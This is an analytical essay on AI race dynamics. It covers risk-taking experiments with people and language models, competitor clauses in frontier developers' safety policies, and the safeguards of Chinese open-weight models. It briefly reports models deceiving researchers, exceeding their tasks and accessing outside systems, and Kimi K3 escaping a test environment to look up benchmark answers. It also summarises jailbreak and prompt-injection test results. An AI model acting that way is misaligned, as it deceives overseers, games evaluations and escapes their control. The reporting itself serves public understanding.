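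The findings that gave the paper its title came from a later search through the sequence of moves. The clearest is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after a rival had. In one of the simpler regressions, a rival's Unsafe move in the previous round multiplies the odds that a player chooses Unsafe by about 2.3, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

Players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often, but this result is much less robust. In the fullest regression, after a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player is behind raises the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third. The p-value is 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and it rises to 0.113 if the regression leaves out the player's first move. After a round in which both chose Unsafe, the same regression implies that players who were behind were somewhat less likely to choose Unsafe again.

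One reason the results are unclear is that Unsafe moves create leads. Habitually reckless people therefore tend to be in front, which can hide any tendency of those behind to take more risks. The true effect could be larger than the estimate, or there could be no effect. In the type of regression that Domingos and Han preregistered, which allows each pair its own general level of recklessness, the effects of falling behind (p = 0.064) and of a rival's Unsafe move (p = 0.057) both narrowly miss significance.

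Domingos and Han acknowledge that these associations do not show that one move caused the next. A computer opponent that made Unsafe moves at random would be a better test. They also built an evolutionary model in which simulated players tend to copy strategies that earn more, and it roughly reproduces the human averages. But the model fits best when the copying is close to random, so it only weakly supports any particular account of what the players were thinking.

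### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game. They first refitted the fullest regression to the original human data and matched its main coefficients to within 0.002. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but replicating the experiment would require new participants.

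Seven models then played, each against a copy of itself. The table shows how often they chose Unsafe in the first five rounds and which piece of information best predicted their later moves.

| Player | Unsafe moves | Best predictor of the next move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap in progress |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
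| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% | Maximum risk for two, rival's last move for one |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is almost the same as people's, but it played differently. Pham and colleagues sorted all the races by eleven common patterns of play. People used all eleven, while about half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none. The other models mostly varied less than people, and all of Claude Opus 5's races fell into two patterns.

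Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was high, whereas people kept choosing Unsafe even when the odds were very bad. Opus 5's strategy works very well for two identical players, because its average result is close to the better of the two averages calculated above. It might do badly against a different opponent, because a rival that made one Unsafe move and then copied Opus 5's moves would win by half a step.

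The evidence is mixed on whether models take more risks when they fall behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading or tied than when last, perhaps because players who took more risks had already moved ahead. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time regardless of its position.

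The description of the executive affected the models' moves far more than anything in the race did. Changing it from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised the rate of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk made almost no difference to their moves. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers measured an attitude in people but gave the models something close to an instruction.

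It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested understanding only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven players. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Larger models would probably do better, but five of the seven players were small, cheap versions, so the results are a poor guide to what their makers' best models would do.

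### Advice from models

The US military already uses such systems for everyday work and is giving three million military and civilian staff access to ChatGPT and Grok, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Everyday work is very different from asking a model whether to shorten safety testing because China is catching up. But defence ministries and intelligence agencies are exploring how AI might support decisions in a crisis, according to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026).

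Payne had three models lead nuclear-armed states through 21 simulated crises. None ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, but which model won depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline and a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. Payne also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China crisis. Models are not always more hawkish than people, however, since three of the seven models in the race game were more cautious. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame between two AI-controlled nuclear powers, and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the source of such escalation is still unknown.

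The advice a government or company gets from a model might depend on which model it bought and how a junior official worded the question. Two rivals with the same facts could get opposite recommendations, and a minister who likes to hear that taking risks works could easily get a model to agree. A human adviser can flatter a minister too, but is unlikely to swing from almost always cautious to almost always reckless because of a short description in the briefing. People would probably ask a model for analysis rather than a single move, which would give them a chance to notice bad reasoning.

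### From paid volunteers to governments

The human results are hard to apply to states, mainly because every participant had a rival. Domingos and Han varied the danger but kept the competition the same, so their results don't show how often people would have chosen Unsafe without a competitor, or with a friendly one. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of rivalry from the appeal of a higher payoff. It also can't separate the effect of foreign rivalry from that of domestic rivalry, because the participants played companies and didn't know the nationality of the person they faced.

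The volunteers also had only £2 at stake, which may have made them more reckless. On the other hand, unlike a developer, they bore the whole loss themselves.

Using ordinary people may be a smaller problem than it looks. Guntermann and Lenz report in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* that Kertzer's 2022 comparison of parallel experiments on political elites and the public found significant differences in only 19 of 162 effects. This does not show that elites and the public would behave alike in a race. Governments and companies also make decisions in groups, and in experiments groups tend to be more competitive than individuals and closer to the self-interested calculation that game theory assumes.

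The players had no voters to answer to either. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered American voters polled in April 2026 preferred stricter AI rules even if the lead might pass to China. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats think it is important for the United States to be the leader in AI. A president might feel pressure to adopt stricter rules or to protect the lead, depending on whose votes are at stake.

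Each player saw the rival's last move, total progress and accumulated risk on the screen. States don't have such exact information about their rivals. Pew Research Center found that three times as many Americans say China is ahead in AI as say the United States is, although China's best models are some months behind. If falling behind does make competitors reckless, a government that is ahead could also act recklessly because it wrongly believes it is behind.

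The laboratory game also has no treaties or inspections, and its players cannot talk to each other. *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise in which people act as the United States, China and AI companies, includes agreements, elections and espionage. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of it and reports that companies generally raced, stressing safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Blocs usually formed along national lines. The losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI, which players in the laboratory game could not do.

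Players in these games did reach agreements, usually after governments intervened, but deception was common and trust was hard to establish. Good outcomes almost always required coordination. This evidence comes from the recollections of three facilitators, who ran the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. They did not count how often a player cut back on safety after falling behind.

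## Company safety rules that depend on what rivals do

The published safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each describe capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and the safeguards that such a model needs. Each policy also has some form of competitor clause, which lets the company relax a safeguard because of what another developer has done.

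### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

The clause applies when another frontier developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if:

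- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI says the last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It would work between two companies that both followed it, because neither could make its safeguards weaker than the other's. But a developer with no such rule can weaken its safeguards as much as it likes, and OpenAI then only has to be more protective than that developer. If the rival releases an open-weight model, whose safeguards users can remove, almost any safeguard is more protective.

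A rival's model can also affect OpenAI's ordinary safety judgements, to which the three conditions do not apply. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. In the same revision, OpenAI also narrowed the policy by no longer tracking persuasion as a severe risk. It said persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria, and did not justify the change by pointing to a competitor.

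### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in 2023, promising to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

Anthropic's promise already had an exception in the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company promised to pause training if its security fell short and, in an extreme case, to delete a model's weights. Under a footnote, however, it might lower its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and make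 the case for regulation to the US government. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to stay safer than the rival.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy (February 2026) made this reasoning the basis of the whole document. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever others do from the stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. It does not commit to adopting the stricter ones on its own. Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements by itself.

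The trouble with tests would exist even if Anthropic had no competitors. Rivalry between states probably contributed to the political climate, since Anthropic complains that policymakers now put "AI competitiveness and economic growth" first, and the Trump administration describes competitiveness as a race for global dominance. The strictest security requirements also have a foreign cause, since they are meant to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, according to which this level of security is impossible at present and will likely require help from national security agencies. China may therefore have influenced the new policy without any Chinese company releasing anything.

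Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts more weight on competition between developers. It warns that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company adds that this has not happened yet. It was preparing for what competitors might do, so no particular release can have triggered the change. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The remark could equally refer to a US competitor such as OpenAI or a Chinese one such as DeepSeek.

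The latest version of Anthropic's safety rules, from July 2026, sets out what the company will do in three situations involving "highly capable" models. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if its research work has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
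- **Every competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors at this level can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

The list leaves out the situation most like a race, in which Anthropic is level with a careless rival. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not promise to. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

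An American rival is more likely than a Chinese one to end Anthropic's lead, because the other leading American developers are closer behind. But a Chinese developer could easily release Anthropic from the duty to match careful competitors, because that duty depends on strong evidence about every competitor at that level, and such evidence is probably harder to get from a foreign company.

### Google's judgement of marginal risk

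Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models as one factor when it assesses whether the risk of misuse is acceptable. Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if a similar public model has few safeguards. Google may also accept weaker protection against theft than it recommends, as long as the protection at least matches what other developers give to similar models.

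For models that could speed up or automate AI research, Google applies the comparison with rivals to security but leaves it out of its list of factors for judging other safeguards. It does not explain why. One possible reason is that a second dangerous research system could add a lot of risk even if one already exists.

Google's clause is the loosest of the three because it sets no standard for confirming a rival's conduct and does not require Google's safeguards against misuse to be better than the rival's. Google must still find the remaining risk acceptable.

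### Who decides and who finds out

| Company | Who decides | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group. The board can reverse the decision. | That it has lowered its requirements, and information showing that it is still more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic | Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the comparison with rivals plays a major role. | How its models and safeguards compare with rivals', how this affected its decision, the benefits of going ahead, and what it did to promote regulation |
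| Google | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Nothing specific about rivals. It aims to inform governments of a serious unmitigated danger to the public. |

OpenAI's chief executive appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, directly or through a delegate, and can decide without them. The only real internal check is the board, which has a committee to review such decisions. Anthropic's arrangement is formally stronger because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint directors, has to agree. But Anthropic needs the Trust's agreement only if it concludes that the comparison with rivals plays a major role, and it has to make extra disclosures only if it also considers the risk from the whole industry high.

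Google's policy gives outsiders the least basis for checking the company's decisions. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, is positive about the latest revision overall but describes the governance section as thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement. If Google released a model partly because a Chinese one was already available with weaker safeguards, the public might never learn that this was a reason.

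### After DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close at reasoning to the best public model from its American rival OpenAI. A week later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised R1 and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", openly linking a faster release schedule to the Chinese model.

It is harder to show that the faster schedule reduced testing. On 17 January, before R1 came out, Altman announced that OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3-mini, was finished, thanked the outside researchers who had tested its safety, and promised it within a couple of weeks. OpenAI released it on that schedule, on 31 January. The faster schedule is more likely to have affected later releases, though Altman did not say which ones OpenAI would bring forward.

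R1 had a clearer effect on OpenAI's attitude to open-weight models. Altman soon conceded that the company had been on the wrong side of history about them. After postponing the release in July 2025 to run more safety tests, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, in August. It also trained a version to be as dangerous as possible and compared it with existing open-weight models, several of them Chinese. It concluded that gpt-oss would add little to the biological capabilities already available.

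The reasoning is the same as in a competitor clause, and the rivals were foreign. But OpenAI did not strictly need the comparison, because it had also found that even the dangerous version fell short of High capability.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that DeepSeek's progress made export controls more important. A company can respond to a foreign rival in this way, by asking its government to slow the rival down, without changing its own testing.

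### Shorter tests

In April 2025, the month OpenAI revised its framework, the Financial Times reported that the company's staff and outside testers had only days for safety reviews, where they once had months. The newspaper's anonymous sources blamed competition, and the rivals it named were Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, all American. Chinese competition may have added to the pressure, but this evidence points mainly to domestic rivals.

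OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process faster. Its framework partly supports this explanation. Advances in reasoning let the company produce better models more often and with less training, so it planned to rely on automated tests and use occasional, slower expert studies to check those tests. Shorter testing is not necessarily worse if computers now do the same work faster than people did.

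Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models posed biological risks, but the results remained ambiguous. It reports that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Frequent releases therefore make safety evidence less useful even when companies finish their tests. A company could fix this by waiting for the results, but it would then fall behind any competitor that did not wait.

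### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026. On 7 August, it disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in a coming model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

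The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Slowing down was milder than halting, but OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical. OpenAI reached that conclusion on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and launched the model as GPT-6 Astra the same month.

In August, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had also accessed external systems during internal tests of its hacking ability. The company responded to this accident by tightening its controls and pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

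The new monitoring increases the computing power needed by about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Most of the race models assume that safety measures slow development, and this increase is large enough to matter. A competitor that skipped the monitoring could use that computing power for research or charge customers less.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that in tests the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks (summarised in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

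OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even though its rivals were not going to wait, which it would not have done in a pure race to the bottom. Its public explanation concerned the test results and did not mention any rival, foreign or American. But the decision probably cost OpenAI less than it seems. GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old, and OpenAI had launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before. The main selling point of GPT-6.1 Astra was that it could do more work without human help, and few customers would want to leave a model unsupervised if it exceeded its instructions. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

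OpenAI has since acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. The shelved model and the paused training run make the statement credible, even though OpenAI has an interest in appearing careful. OpenAI also wants to go further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document a frontier model's safety before continuing any reinforcement learning run. It announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the competitor clause may change.

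### Whether a careful developer should keep up

Anthropic defends competitor clauses by arguing that a careful developer that stops alone can no longer do safety research or influence other developers, leaving less careful companies to build the most advanced models. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for version 3, thinks the earlier specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious public goals. Anthropic adds that changing the policy openly was more honest than keeping its old promise in name by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply.

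Anthropic has influenced its rivals' safety rules. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and OpenAI notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. But Anthropic did this with a strict promise in 2023, when OpenAI had the better model. This suggests that a developer can influence rivals without having the best model, although they might have ignored a company that was years behind.

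Zvi objects that Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous, and treats the change as a matter of trust. If a company can drop a commitment before it becomes hard to keep, competitors and governments have little reason to rely on the next one. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to slowing down. A competitor clause makes such a commitment much less credible, because rivals know they can end it by going faster.

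In Gan's calibration, a laboratory that slows down alone reduces the risk far less than a common rule would, but the reduction still has value. The model does not include any influence the laboratory loses by slowing down.

Every developer can also believe that it is the careful one. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators. Each may be right about his own company's position, but neither company slows down as a result.

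A competitor clause is easier to justify when the careless rival is Chinese than when it is American, because Congress could bind two American companies to the same rule but has no such power over a developer in China. Anthropic itself recommends that outside bodies judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers, and that countries harmonise their standards. Even with a Chinese rival, the company would need to show that the rival's model was already capable enough to create the danger, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not add to it.

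## Chinese open-weight models and China's own rules

An American developer that relaxes a safeguard because of competition from China assumes that its Chinese rivals are close behind and less careful. Outsiders can check both assumptions fairly well, because many leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can test.

### Why Chinese developers publish weights

One reason Chinese companies publish their models' weights is a shortage of advanced chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the United States' share of the AI computing power installed since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%. A company that keeps its weights secret has to run the model for every customer, which takes a lot of chips. If it publishes the weights, users and other companies can do much of that work on their own machines.

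Open weights also help Chinese companies win customers abroad. A foreign bank that won't send its data to a server in Beijing can run a Chinese model on its own servers, often very cheaply. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models attack a simulated company network. It estimated that each attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

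Some users also find American models too cautious. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It used a Chinese open model instead, as its chief executive told the UN Security Council, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Hugging Face had a good reason to choose a model without those safeguards, which makes this a counterexample to Klaassen and McDonald's argument that competition for users rewards safeguards.

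Publishing weights doesn't guarantee that people will use them. According to CAISI, the US government's testing institute, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1 had in its own.

The Chinese state encourages open-weight releases. Hajdari (2026) reports in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that President Xi Jinping urged other countries in July 2026 to embrace the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. Two days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 that month, Beijing's city government promoted it in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). But Alibaba and DeepSeek were already publishing weights in 2023, two years before the State Council's AI plan endorsed open source, so policy probably reinforced a commercial habit. Kulacki also relays a Chinese academic's account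 of hundreds of smaller AI companies competing with one another. Giving a model away is a cheap way for such a company to get noticed, regardless of what the Americans are doing.

### Accountability after the download

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. Before release, it can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often undo this training easily.

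In Bovens's terms, a forum can still question the developer and impose consequences. A Chinese regulator could fine Moonshot or close its chatbot, but neither would bring back the copies. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, used security patches that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. If a criminal did the same with a modified copy, Z.ai could blame whoever had modified it, who might be anonymous, and the company renting out the computers could say it did not know what was running on them.

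Open weights make accountability easier by letting outsiders test a model without the developer's permission, whereas a closed developer can choose its evaluators and limit what they see. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argues that openness improves safety because more people can find a model's weaknesses and build defences. Nvidia profits when more people run AI models, but the argument doesn't depend on Huang's motives. It is stronger for faults that users can fix in their own copies than for skills that an attacker would want to keep.

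Even so, outsiders get only part of the information they need. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Testers can find out what a model does, but they have to take the developer's word for what it was trained on. Licences add little protection. Moonshot attached a restrictive licence to Kimi K3, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Those terms may influence a law-abiding company but are unlikely to deter a criminal.

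### How DeepSeek and Kimi models did in safety tests

Within days of R1's release in January 2025, researchers at Cisco, an American technology company, and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on it, using an automated method to get around its safeguards. All 50 worked. The result attracted a lot of attention, but the same method worked nearly as often, 96% of the time, on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. It worked 86% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only 26% of the time on OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model like R1.

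CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, from September 2025, found a wider gap between Chinese and American models. R1-0528, an updated and safer version of R1, complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. Software agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were reading.

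CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which wants the world to buy American models, so outside confirmation of its findings is useful. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since found similarly weak safeguards. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused to help with hacking tasks, but AISI's testers got past the refusals by asking again.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model was well behind the best American ones, but that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The results below include the score for American models from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

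| Test | Who ran it | Chinese model | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests answered after a jailbreak | CAISI | DeepSeek R1-0528: 94% | 8% |
| CVE-Bench, a hacking test | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking: 50.5%; DeepSeek V3.1: 36.7% | GPT-5: 65.6%; gpt-oss: 42.2% |
| ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on Chrome's V8 engine | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3: 32% | Leading models: 76% |
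| Attacks in that test that could run any code on the target | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | Leading models: 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3: 17 on average | Leading models: 28.5 on average |

For the Kimi K3 tests, the institutes switched off the closed American models' outer safeguards to measure each model's maximum capability. Ordinary customers would face those safeguards, so the table probably understates how much easier it was to get K3 to help with an attack. However, no one was defending the simulated company, and K3 completed the whole attack in only one of ten attempts.

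Competition might explain the weak safeguards, but so might a shortage of computing power. Industry observers told Hajdari that many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training and use what they have to improve capability. If they are right, American limits on chip sales could be making Chinese models less safe, as the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies. DeepSeek also leaves some safety work to companies that use its open weights. When it published its safety tests of R1 in *Nature* in 2025, it advised these companies to add risk controls like those in its own service.

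### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

Moonshot had built the model by giving K3 much more post-training, the later stages in which a developer shapes a model's skills and behaviour. The model's ability to hack grew with this training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot traced the increase to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

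Moonshot then used an in-house test to measure how the cuts had affected the model's hacking ability. The model gets a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. It has three attempts to build an attack that can run any code on the target while the usual defences are on. The released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts. K3 had solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash 85.7%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

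These numbers show that Moonshot exercised some restraint, since it had a stronger model and chose to give away a weaker one. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's model in this test, so anyone looking for a free hacking tool would have gained more from its release. Moonshot also published the comparison, which Maier calls rare. Other developers could easily do the same.

But the restraint was modest: the extra training had raised the score by 57 points, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of that gain. The released model still solved well over twice as many tasks as K3. Someone with the weights and enough suitable data might also be able to restore some of the lost skill with further training.

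The 81% figure is hard to interpret because Moonshot used its own test. K3 solved a third of the tasks in that test but never ran arbitrary code in the governments' Chrome test, so Moonshot's tasks were probably easier.

On 8 December, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AISI, reported that K3.1 Pro had matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. No open-weight model had previously reached that level, though neither model completed the hardest network. So even after the cuts, Moonshot had publicly released a model with hacking skills that only the leading closed models had about five months earlier.

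Moonshot had not promised anything much stricter. According to Maier, its stated principle is that open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also says that capability should spread gradually and that open models help defenders, for example by checking code that nobody has reviewed for years. The principle is similar to Google's safety policy, under which a model adds little risk if a similar one is already available. When American developers release a model that is better at hacking, Moonshot's limit rises too. The limit also ignores the difference between a closed model with monitoring and an open one without it.

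Rivalry between states may have made Moonshot more careful. The White House had accused the company in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and K3 drew more scrutiny in August when it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Mozilla reports that Washington also debated a ban on open models that summer and decided against it. Moonshot therefore had good reason to show Americans that it could release a model responsibly. But the reasons it gave concern misuse and the needs of defenders, and it could have had the same worries without pressure from Washington. Its internal discussions might show whether that pressure influenced it, but no outside body has published them.

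### How far ahead the United States is

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures closed models' lead over open-weight models in days. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched its score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

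The lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it then grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. Politicians can therefore sound alarmed about China by quoting the lag on the day of a Chinese release, or confident by quoting it a few months later. Comparing lags at release avoids this problem. R1's was 130 days, K3's 95 and K3.1 Pro's 64.

The lead looks longer in hacking ability. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in October that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. K3.1 Pro's weights had not yet been released. AISI estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and its December tests suggest that the gap has broadly held since.

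Both measures compare open models with closed ones, which only roughly amounts to comparing China with the United States. The best closed models are American and the best open ones are Chinese, but China has closed models too. According to the Stanford figures Hajdari cites, Dola-Seed 2.0, from the Chinese company ByteDance, was 2.7% behind the leading American model in March 2026. American developers may also have better models they have not released, as Raschka notes, so the real lead could be shorter or longer than either figure.

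The choice of measure matters to an American company deciding how long to test a model. The eight-week test promised by the fictional Northgate would use 56 days of a 64-day lead, leaving about a week. If the company is mainly worried about hacking, and its lead there is six months, it could run the test three times. AISI also sees the gap as time for defenders to repair their systems with the best closed models before attackers get similar models without safeguards. Releasing a closed model sooner starts that period sooner but does not necessarily make it longer.

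### What China requires of its developers

Chinese developers must follow rules that have no equivalent in American federal law. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also polices the internet. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered.

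The assessment mostly covers what a chatbot may say. A technical standard published in 2024 lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. Developers must prepare a set of questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. It may refuse no more than 5% of another set that it should answer, which prevents developers from making it refuse too broadly.

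Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video. Content that could mislead people must carry a visible or audible label, with another in the file's metadata. Platforms must check the metadata for these labels and warn users about content that appears to be AI-generated.

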